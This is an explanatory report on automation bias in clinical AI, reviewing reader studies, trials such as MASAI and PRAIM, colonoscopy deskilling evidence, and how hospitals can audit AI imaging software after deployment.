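In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues in Nottingham asked 10 readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme to read 60 mammography cases while cameras tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read all the cases without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

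The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the software missed fell from 71% (about 10 cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

Readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) on the missed cancers, at 0.44 per second with AI and 0.47 without. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which reports on the full paper published in *Radiology* in July 2026, cases without marks took a median of 25 seconds to read, so the difference amounts to less than one fixation over that time. The researchers interpret it as reduced search effort, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain why readers missed almost half the cancers they had found alone. They may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

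Surprisingly, readers made fewer false alarms with AI even on the 14 healthy cases that the software had marked, where median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In an example shown by AuntMinnie, the software placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked the mammogram without AI, but only two did with it. Readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

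However, if the readers had become more reluctant to call women back for further tests by the second session, they would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whatever the software displayed. The design can't rule this out, because unaided reading always came first and no group read the cases twice without AI. Checking the readers' sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the software did mark would help, because a general reluctance would have lowered that too.

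An older experiment adds evidence that the software has a real effect. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two separate groups of readers, only one of which used computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of marking software. On cancers that the software had missed, readers with the software gave the right answer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it, according to Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Because the groups were separate, the order of the sessions can't explain the gap, though a difference in skill between the groups might explain part of it.

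### Cancers lost and cancers gained

A hospital needs to know whether radiologists find more cancers with the software than without it. If a is the software's sensitivity, s₁ is the readers' sensitivity on cancers that it marks and s₀ is their sensitivity on cancers that it misses, then

team sensitivity = a·s₁ + (1 − a)·s₀

Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 cancers. If the readers' sensitivity on the ten it misses falls from 71% to 39%, they find 3.2 fewer cancers. To make up for this, they would have to find 3.2 more of the other 90, a gain in sensitivity of about 3.6 percentage points.

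If the readers alone find 85% of the 90 cancers and 71% of the ten, they find 83.6 in total. If the software changes those rates to 90% and 39%, they find 84.9. The total is slightly higher because four or five women are diagnosed whose cancers the readers would have missed alone, but about three women go undiagnosed whose cancers the readers would have found without help.

The gain that readers need on marked cancers depends heavily on how many the software misses. The table assumes the same 32-point loss throughout.

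| Software's sensitivity | Cancers missed per 100 | Gain needed on marked cancers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 35 | 17.2 points |
| 80% | 20 | 8.0 points |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 points |
| 95% | 5 | 1.7 points |

The first row matches the software's sensitivity in the Nottingham experiment. The researchers selected cases based on the software's errors, so the experiment does not show that the product does more harm than good.

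The 32-point loss may not be constant. Radiologists who work with very accurate software have more reason to trust an unmarked scan, so s₀ could fall as a rises. Even then, better software would probably be worth having. If it missed only five cancers in 100 and readers trusted it completely, they would find none of those five instead of 71% of them. A gain of 3.7 percentage points on the other 95 would offset that loss, but readers can't improve that much if they already find 98% of the marked cancers without the software.

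Another eye-tracking experiment, whose cases were not selected for the software's mistakes in the same way, had a more favourable result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues tested 12 radiologists on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. According to RSNA, the radiologists were better with AI at rating cancers as more suspicious than healthy cases, but there was no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. This is compatible with the Nottingham result because Gommers and colleagues averaged over right and wrong advice, whereas Taib and colleagues isolated the wrong advice.

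### Conflicting results on false alarms

Bernstein and colleagues found that false alarms from AI badly misled radiologists. Their experiment is also closer to the man's case, because it concerned possible lung cancers. Five radiologists judged whether each of 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, called for a follow-up CT. They read the same images in four sessions at least a month apart, the first without AI.

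In the other three sessions, the researchers labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal" and presented the labels as the output of an AI program. They mislabelled the X-rays of four of the patients with cancer and eight of the healthy patients. They told the radiologists either that the AI results would stay on file or that they would not. In the last session, they also drew a box around the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled "Abnormal".

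| Session | Cancers missed, wrong "Normal" label | Healthy patients sent for CT, wrong "Abnormal" label |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and each is based on few readings (20 for the missed cancers and 40 for the healthy patients). The rise over the session without AI is still large in every row.

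*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found that false alarms could mislead some readers, but not all. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans from 20 patients. Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm in the same cases, they rated only 7 of the 30 as unremarkable. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI.

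Several differences could explain why the Nottingham readers resisted false alarms. They were experienced, they saw a numerical score beside each mark, and they may have learned to discount the marks because most of the healthy cases had some. Bernstein and colleagues displayed "Abnormal" without a score, read it aloud and told the radiologists that the program performed well. An experiment that varied one of these factors at a time could show which ones matter.

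This disagreement affects how a hospital should set the alert threshold. Taib and colleagues recommend thresholds that minimise missed cancers, reasoning that readers can dismiss the extra false alarms. This advice is good only where readers do dismiss them. The extra alarms may also slow reading, since cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for cases with none, though some of the heavily marked cases probably took longer because they showed something suspicious.

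### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Failing to benefit from correct AI advice is just as important a problem for a hospital that has paid for accurate software. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists different combinations of information. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did. The latest version (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same finding.

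The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of their own readings.

A hypothetical calculation shows the effect of these errors. Suppose one in ten patients with a nodule like the man's has cancer, which gives odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a feature that is nine times as common in cancers as in harmless nodules, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The AI's score is also nine times as common in cancers. If the score were independent evidence, it would raise the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the model had only detected the feature she had already seen, its score would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 50%.

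The best answer usually lies between the two, because the radiologist and the model analyse the same image. If she treats the score as independent but gives it a weight of three instead of nine, she gets odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Her two errors may roughly cancel for this patient, but they won't for every patient.

Radiologists can rely too little on AI on average and still show automation bias on particular scans. A radiologist who gives the software half the weight it deserves will still shift her judgement towards its wrong answers, and she will also lose part of the benefit of its correct ones.

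Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital would do best to assign each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This is reasonable based on average accuracy, but it would remove radiologists from some cases, and they are the people most likely to notice when an altered image has caused the AI to make an error.

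### Differences between radiologists

The average also hides large differences between radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which shares all four of that paper's authors, analysed 140 radiologists' readings of 324 patient cases. For each of 15 possible findings on a chest X-ray, the radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured its distance from a reference value.

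Without AI, the radiologists' average error ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error to a 1.3-point increase. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

The weaker radiologists also did not reliably gain more from AI than the stronger ones. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another to avoid regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to make unusually many mistakes without AI will probably do better on her next attempt whether or not she has help, so comparing the two attempts makes the AI look beneficial. When they used the same cases for both measurements, a strong but false relationship appeared between weaker unaided skill and greater benefit from AI.

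Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI that was usually close to right, while Dratsch and colleagues measured the response to errors and found that experience offered some protection. This difference could explain why their findings on experience seem to conflict. An inexperienced radiologist might lose more from wrong advice but also gain more from right advice, leaving her overall benefit no different from a senior colleague's.

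The accuracy of the AI's prediction was a better guide to its effect on radiologists' error than their backgrounds were. When the prediction was within 20 points of the reference value, it reduced their error by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by an average of 16.8 points. Only 371 readings involved predictions that far off, compared with 176,130 for the accurate ones, but a hospital could reasonably worry about them because a patient's treatment may depend on a single reading.

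Predictions that were too low did less harm than those that were too high, and moderately low ones helped. This conflicts with the Nottingham experiment, in which missed cancers caused the harm. Radiologists may tend to overestimate the probability of uncommon findings, so a low prediction would often correct them. Yu and colleagues warn against using this pattern to infer how people think, since the true probability and the radiologist's own estimate both vary with the AI's prediction.

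### Wrong advice from a language model

Physicians who consult a chatbot can also receive wrong advice, written in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

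Three other physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given accurate recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given recommendations containing errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

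The average may understate the effect. If the errors harmed only the three altered cases and the scores cover all six, the loss on the altered cases was about twice the average loss. The comparison group had accurate advice, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done with no advice. Random assignment removes the problem of session order that affects the Nottingham result.

### Explanations as a remedy

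Explaining an AI prediction could help clinicians if the explanation exposed the software's mistake. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, tested this on hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

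Predictions from models that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Normal models with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points over the baseline.

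University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so they did not fail because they were unfaithful to the model. The clinicians had these highlights on their screens and still followed the advice. They may not have known how to read the highlighted images, or may have assumed the model had found something there that they couldn't see.

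Heat maps worked much better in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without AI, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommended grades by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding on their own grade, they followed the altered grade in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heat maps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

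Two features of the design may have made the heat maps seem more helpful than they are. The radiologists always saw the heat maps in the last session, when they were reading the same examinations for the third time. The researchers also created the errors artificially, by altering the grade. The heat map presumably still reflected the model's original analysis, so it could contradict the altered grade. When a model makes its own mistake, the grade and the heat map come from the same faulty analysis, and the map may make the mistake look convincing.

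The statistical adjustment also shrank the effect. In the raw counts, the odds of following a wrong grade with heat maps were about 0.38 times the odds without them. After adjustment, they were 0.56 times.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which saliency heat maps added almost nothing to accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs and were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The experiment tested ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to wrong advice, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from the prediction.

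*AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared local explanations, which point to evidence in the patient's own X-ray, with global ones, which describe how the model reaches its decisions in general. The experiment involved 220 physicians and also varied whether the advice was right and how confident the AI appeared. As the title indicates, the type of explanation affected both the physicians' performance and their trust. Trust is a poor measure of success here, because an explanation can make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones.

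These experiments don't justify relying on heat maps to protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues ran by far the largest one, with random assignment and errors that came from a model, and found that heat maps gave almost no protection.

### Confidence displays and training

A warning that varies from case to case seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated their design with 72 physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations again contained serious errors, but this time every physician received them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light.

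The physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anything from trivial to large. The researchers did not test the benchmark figure and the lights separately, so the trial can't show which helped.

Three language models from different families each rated ChatGPT's recommendation, and the display showed the average of their ratings rather than ChatGPT's own confidence. This should work well for errors that the other models can recognise, and inserted errors may be easier to recognise than those a model makes naturally. If all the models share a misconception, the display will show a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

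Even a well-calibrated confidence score from a nodule detector can't help clinicians with a nodule that the software didn't mark, unless the image viewer also displays scores below the alert threshold.

Training is the remedy people recommend most readily, but these trials provide little evidence of how well it works. All the physicians in both of Qazi's trials had trained in the use of AI, so there was no untrained group for comparison. In the first trial, 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but untrained physicians might have done worse. Pesapane and colleagues propose more specific training, with lessons on how AI typically fails and discussion of cases in which the reader and the software disagreed. This would at least give radiologists practice at telling wrong advice from right, which they find difficult.

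### Reading the scan before seeing the result

Many researchers suggest that radiologists should form their own opinion before the software displays its result. Pesapane and colleagues also tested this. When radiologists decided first and then saw a wrong AI grade, they changed a correct decision to match it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). When they saw the AI grade first, the figure was 36.1%, only four readings more.

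The 33.9% is clearer evidence of the software's influence because it counts only radiologists who abandoned a correct answer, while the 36.1% includes some who saw the wrong grade first but would have chosen it without any advice. Reading first evidently did not protect radiologists much, at least in an experiment with six readers.

If the viewer records the radiologist's initial reading, an investigator can also establish later whether the software changed her mind. In the man's case, the log would show whether she had noticed the nodule before the software displayed an unmarked scan. Without that entry, the investigator couldn't tell whether she missed it through ordinary oversight or automation bias. Recording the reading adds a step to every scan, and a busy radiologist might enter a hasty first impression to get to the AI result sooner.

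### Telling readers that the AI result stays on file

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether keeping a record of the AI results changes radiologists' decisions. When the radiologists believed that the results would stay on file, they sent 86.0% of the healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly labelled abnormal for a CT, compared with 80.5% when they believed that nobody would save the results. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about two of the 40 readings. When they believed that the results would stay on file, they also missed more of the cancers that the AI had wrongly labelled normal (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

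The researchers assume that radiologists think agreeing with a recorded AI result is safer if a case ends in court. Participants in an experiment face no lawsuit, so the effect could be stronger in a hospital. The evidence is thin, with five radiologists and one significant result, but it suggests that keeping the AI's result, which an audit log must do to be useful, may push radiologists towards agreeing with wrong results. A hospital could reduce this pressure by recording a short reason for each disagreement, so that a radiologist who rejects a mark has evidence to support her decision.

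The boxes that Bernstein and colleagues drew in the last session seemed to help radiologists miss fewer cancers. The share missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the software had labelled these cancers normal and so none of them had a box. The researchers suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the radiologists may equally have done better because they were seeing each image for the fourth time.

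### Limits of reading in a laboratory

Most of these experiments included far more disease and far more AI errors than clinicians would see in a hospital. Half of the patients in Pesapane's and Bernstein's experiments had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred women in breast screening. Clinicians who see frequent errors could become suspicious of the software, in which case the results would underestimate how often wrong advice misleads them. They could also search harder when cancers are frequent than they would at the end of a long screening session. Pesapane and colleagues present their figures as a demonstration that wrong advice misleads radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so in practice.

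Bernstein and colleagues argue that the real effect is probably larger than the one they measured, because they chose cases that radiologists would usually get right. This argument is only partly convincing. Radiologists may well be harder to mislead about an obvious cancer, but if they miss almost no cancers without AI, their performance also has more room to fall.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists the readers' limited experience with AI among the weaknesses of the Nottingham study, along with the use of one vendor's product and the small number of healthy cases without marks. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether their radiologists got better at using the predictions over time. Long experience might teach radiologists which marks to distrust, but it might also make them careless if the software has been right for months. In an editorial that Hall quotes,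 Clauser warns that experienced radiologists who are used to good software might overlook a decline in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its software on its own set of representative cases.

Such a test would measure the software but not the people who rely on it. To measure both, a hospital could occasionally add an old scan with a known cancer to the reading list and hide the software's mark, much as airports test security staff with images of bags containing virtual weapons. The radiologist would not know which scan was the test, no patient's care would depend on it, and the hospital could compare her results with those on similar scans where the mark was visible. In a large department, even a few such scans a month would gradually show how often radiologists find cancers that the software doesn't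 mark.

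## Clinical trials, routine use and incident reports

Reader studies use an unusual mix of cases, so they can't show whether a hospital's patients would be better off with the software. Two large studies of breast screening come closer to showing this. In both, radiologists detected more cancers with AI, even though laboratory evidence suggests that it also makes them miss some. Checking the software in an ordinary hospital afterwards is harder, mainly because few of the patients it clears ever have a test that could reveal a mistake.

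### The MASAI trial

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

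Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, had found 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

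Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women, because screening also detects some tumours that would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis). The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and which are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

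The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%, and the upper limit of the interval, an 18% increase, is just within that margin. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but does not show that it is better. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), though the researchers present these counts only descriptively.

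Sensitivity did improve significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The calculation behind the sensitivity figures shows where the improvement came from:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Without AI, the rounded rates give 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. AI probably led to some of the remaining 1.2 being found earlier than the next screening round would have found them. Others may be overdiagnosed, which would also raise sensitivity.

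The position paper argues that detecting the extra cancers was a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That they were invasive supports this, but overdiagnosis would also tend to produce small tumours that haven't spread. The next screening round would be more informative, because if AI found these cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time.

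The MASAI trial compared mammogram reading by one radiologist with AI, for most women, against reading by two radiologists without it. A hospital where a single radiologist already reads every mammogram would be adding AI without removing a second reader, so it can't assume the same result.

### The PRAIM study

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could choose whether to use an image viewer with AI from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used this viewer.

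The software labelled about 57% of examinations "normal". It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these unsuspicious, the viewer displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without. The unadjusted figures look quite different:

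| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment was necessary because the way radiologists used the software left fewer cancers to find in the AI group. Radiologists could see the "normal" labels in the worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read the examinations labelled normal in the AI viewer, which could present them one after another, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The AI viewer initially couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, and its annotations didn't always display properly for colleagues who used other software.

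Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit from talking to users and changed their analysis plan. They accounted for which radiologists read each examination and how the software had labelled it, giving the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. They checked the method on a comparison in which AI should have made no difference. The difference they found was reassuringly small, at 0.8%, but its confidence interval extended to 11.6%, so the check can't rule out a bias equal to much of the measured benefit.

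Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive, accounted for about 0.6 per 1,000 women of the increase in cancers. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. PRAIM's interval cancer results need two to three years of follow-up, so for now MASAI provides the stronger evidence that AI-supported screening is safe.

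PRAIM also can't show how well any one version of the software performed, because its result is an average over several models. Vara updated the product ten times during the study and changed the underlying AI models three times. Eisemann and colleagues rightly consider these changes realistic.

### How radiologists responded to the labels

The safety net left an unusually clear record of radiologists changing their minds:

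| AI-supported examinations | Number |
|---|---:|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, just over half of those they saw, so they evidently didn't follow the software automatically. Nobody yet knows how many of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from follow-up data.

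They also claim that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, which is probably too strong. Two radiologists read each examination, and an alert appeared when one of them called it unsuspicious in the AI viewer, so the other might have noticed the cancer without it. Still, 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the safety-net alerts could explain most of the measured increase.

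The "normal" label may have had the opposite effect:

| Examinations labelled "normal" | With AI viewer | Without AI viewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women called back anyway | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers confirmed | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Among examinations the software labelled "normal", radiologists with the AI viewer found cancer at little more than half the rate of those without it. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but so could differences between the two groups of women, or chance, since there were only 45 cancers. Radiologists with the AI viewer called back a slightly larger share of these women, which doesn't suggest blind trust in the label.

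### Net benefit with some patients harmed

Radiologists with the AI viewer found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the higher rate. If the whole difference was due to their trusting the label, about 16 women missed a timely diagnosis because of it. The safety net led to as many as 204 diagnoses. AI can therefore improve screening overall if wrong labels are rare, even if they mislead radiologists as they do in the laboratory.

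Cancers in examinations the software labelled "normal" seem to have been rare in PRAIM, making up only 45 of the 2,881 found at screening (1.6%). In the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, the software missed 35% of the cancers because the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the PRAIM examinations labelled "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back.

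A trial measures only the net effect of AI, even though the women who gain from it are not the same women who lose. MASAI's 1.4 extra detected cancers per 1,000 women could mean that AI led to 1.4 additional diagnoses and prevented none, or that it led to 2.0 and prevented 0.6. Nobody can tell which women were affected, because radiologists read each examination either with AI or without it, never both.

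PRAIM's records are incomplete in a similar way. The safety net stored the radiologist's first decision, the alert and her final decision, so the researchers could count the cancers it helped to find. There was no such record of when a "normal" label led a radiologist to look less carefully. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled "normal", compared with 30 seconds on those without a label, but the labelled examinations may have been easier. The researchers could not measure reading times without AI.

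### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

Using AI could also affect how clinicians perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel in which software can mark possible polyps on the live video. A common quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

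*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises results from four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI. The 6-point drop had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change. The doctors found 8 cancers afterwards, compared with 6 before, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

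This finding has several possible explanations besides AI eroding doctors' skills, although many people took it as evidence of that. Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. Tucker, another expert quoted there, says that the department went through major changes during the study.

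Zhou's main concern is that the two groups of patients may have differed. It is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were assigned to that group at random. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The later group had more men (45% against 38%), but men are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised detection slightly and can't explain the drop.

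A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. It measured skill by the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

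| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in the Polish study was 0.69, so a loss that large seems unlikely among these Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

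This was not a direct replication, because the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once doctors no longer have the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill in this group.

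The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* fairly describes the evidence as inconsistent. The Polish result justifies monitoring how clinicians perform without AI but doesn't establish that they lose skill. If they do, they would be poorly prepared if a cyberattack or failed update suddenly made the software unavailable. As Zhou notes, Budzyń and colleagues also ask whether some earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working alone.

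### Local audits

A hospital that buys the software also has to check that it works there. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) gives British departments step-by-step guidance on listing their AI products, auditing the results, tracking how often radiologists disagree with the software and investigating changes. The list should include each product's current version and the year of its installation. A hospital with only this list could not always tell which version had analysed a particular scan, because a product can be updated several times in a year. Vara's product had ten updates in about 20 months.

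The College describes an audit of software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The hospital first audits the software in shadow mode, where clinicians can't see its results, and again once the software is in use. The simplest version covers only the X-rays that the software flagged, so it gives the positive predictive value but can't show what the software missed. A more thorough version compares the software's results with the radiologists' reports, and an expert reviews every disagreement.

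Even the thorough version assumes that a result is correct when the software and the radiologist agree. If both miss a collapsed lung, the audit counts the X-ray as healthy. This can make the software appear to improve when radiologists get worse, as in this invented example:

| | Shadow mode | In use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 200 | 200 |
| Found by the software | 162 | 162 |
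| Found only by the radiologist | 30 | 15 |
| Missed by both | 8 | 23 |
| Software's true sensitivity | 81% | 81% |
| Software's sensitivity in the audit | 84% | 92% |

The software finds the same 162 cases in both periods. When it is in use, radiologists trust its negative results and find only 15 of the cases it misses, instead of 30. The other 15 are missing from the audit, so the software's apparent sensitivity rises from 162 of 192 to 162 of 177.

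The College suggests that a hospital may not need to fully verify the correct diagnoses if it only wants to detect changes over time and always uses the same method. The example counts against this, because the method stays the same and the result still misleads. The hospital could correct for this by having experts reread a random sample of X-rays that both the software and the radiologist called normal, or by searching for patients who received the diagnosis later.

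### A registry across hospitals

The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI results with radiologists' reports from many hospitals. *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) lists what each hospital has to submit for every AI result, including the manufacturer, the model, the date of the analysis and the software version used. The registry also collects details of the scanner and some information about the patient. It replaces patients' and doctors' identifiers with codes that only the submitting hospital can trace back.

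Recording the software version with every result is much more useful than keeping an inventory. If a collapsed-lung detector's results suddenly differed from radiologists' readings more often at every hospital that had installed version 44.1, the update would be the likely cause. If the change occurred at only one hospital, the cause would more likely be its scanner or its patients.

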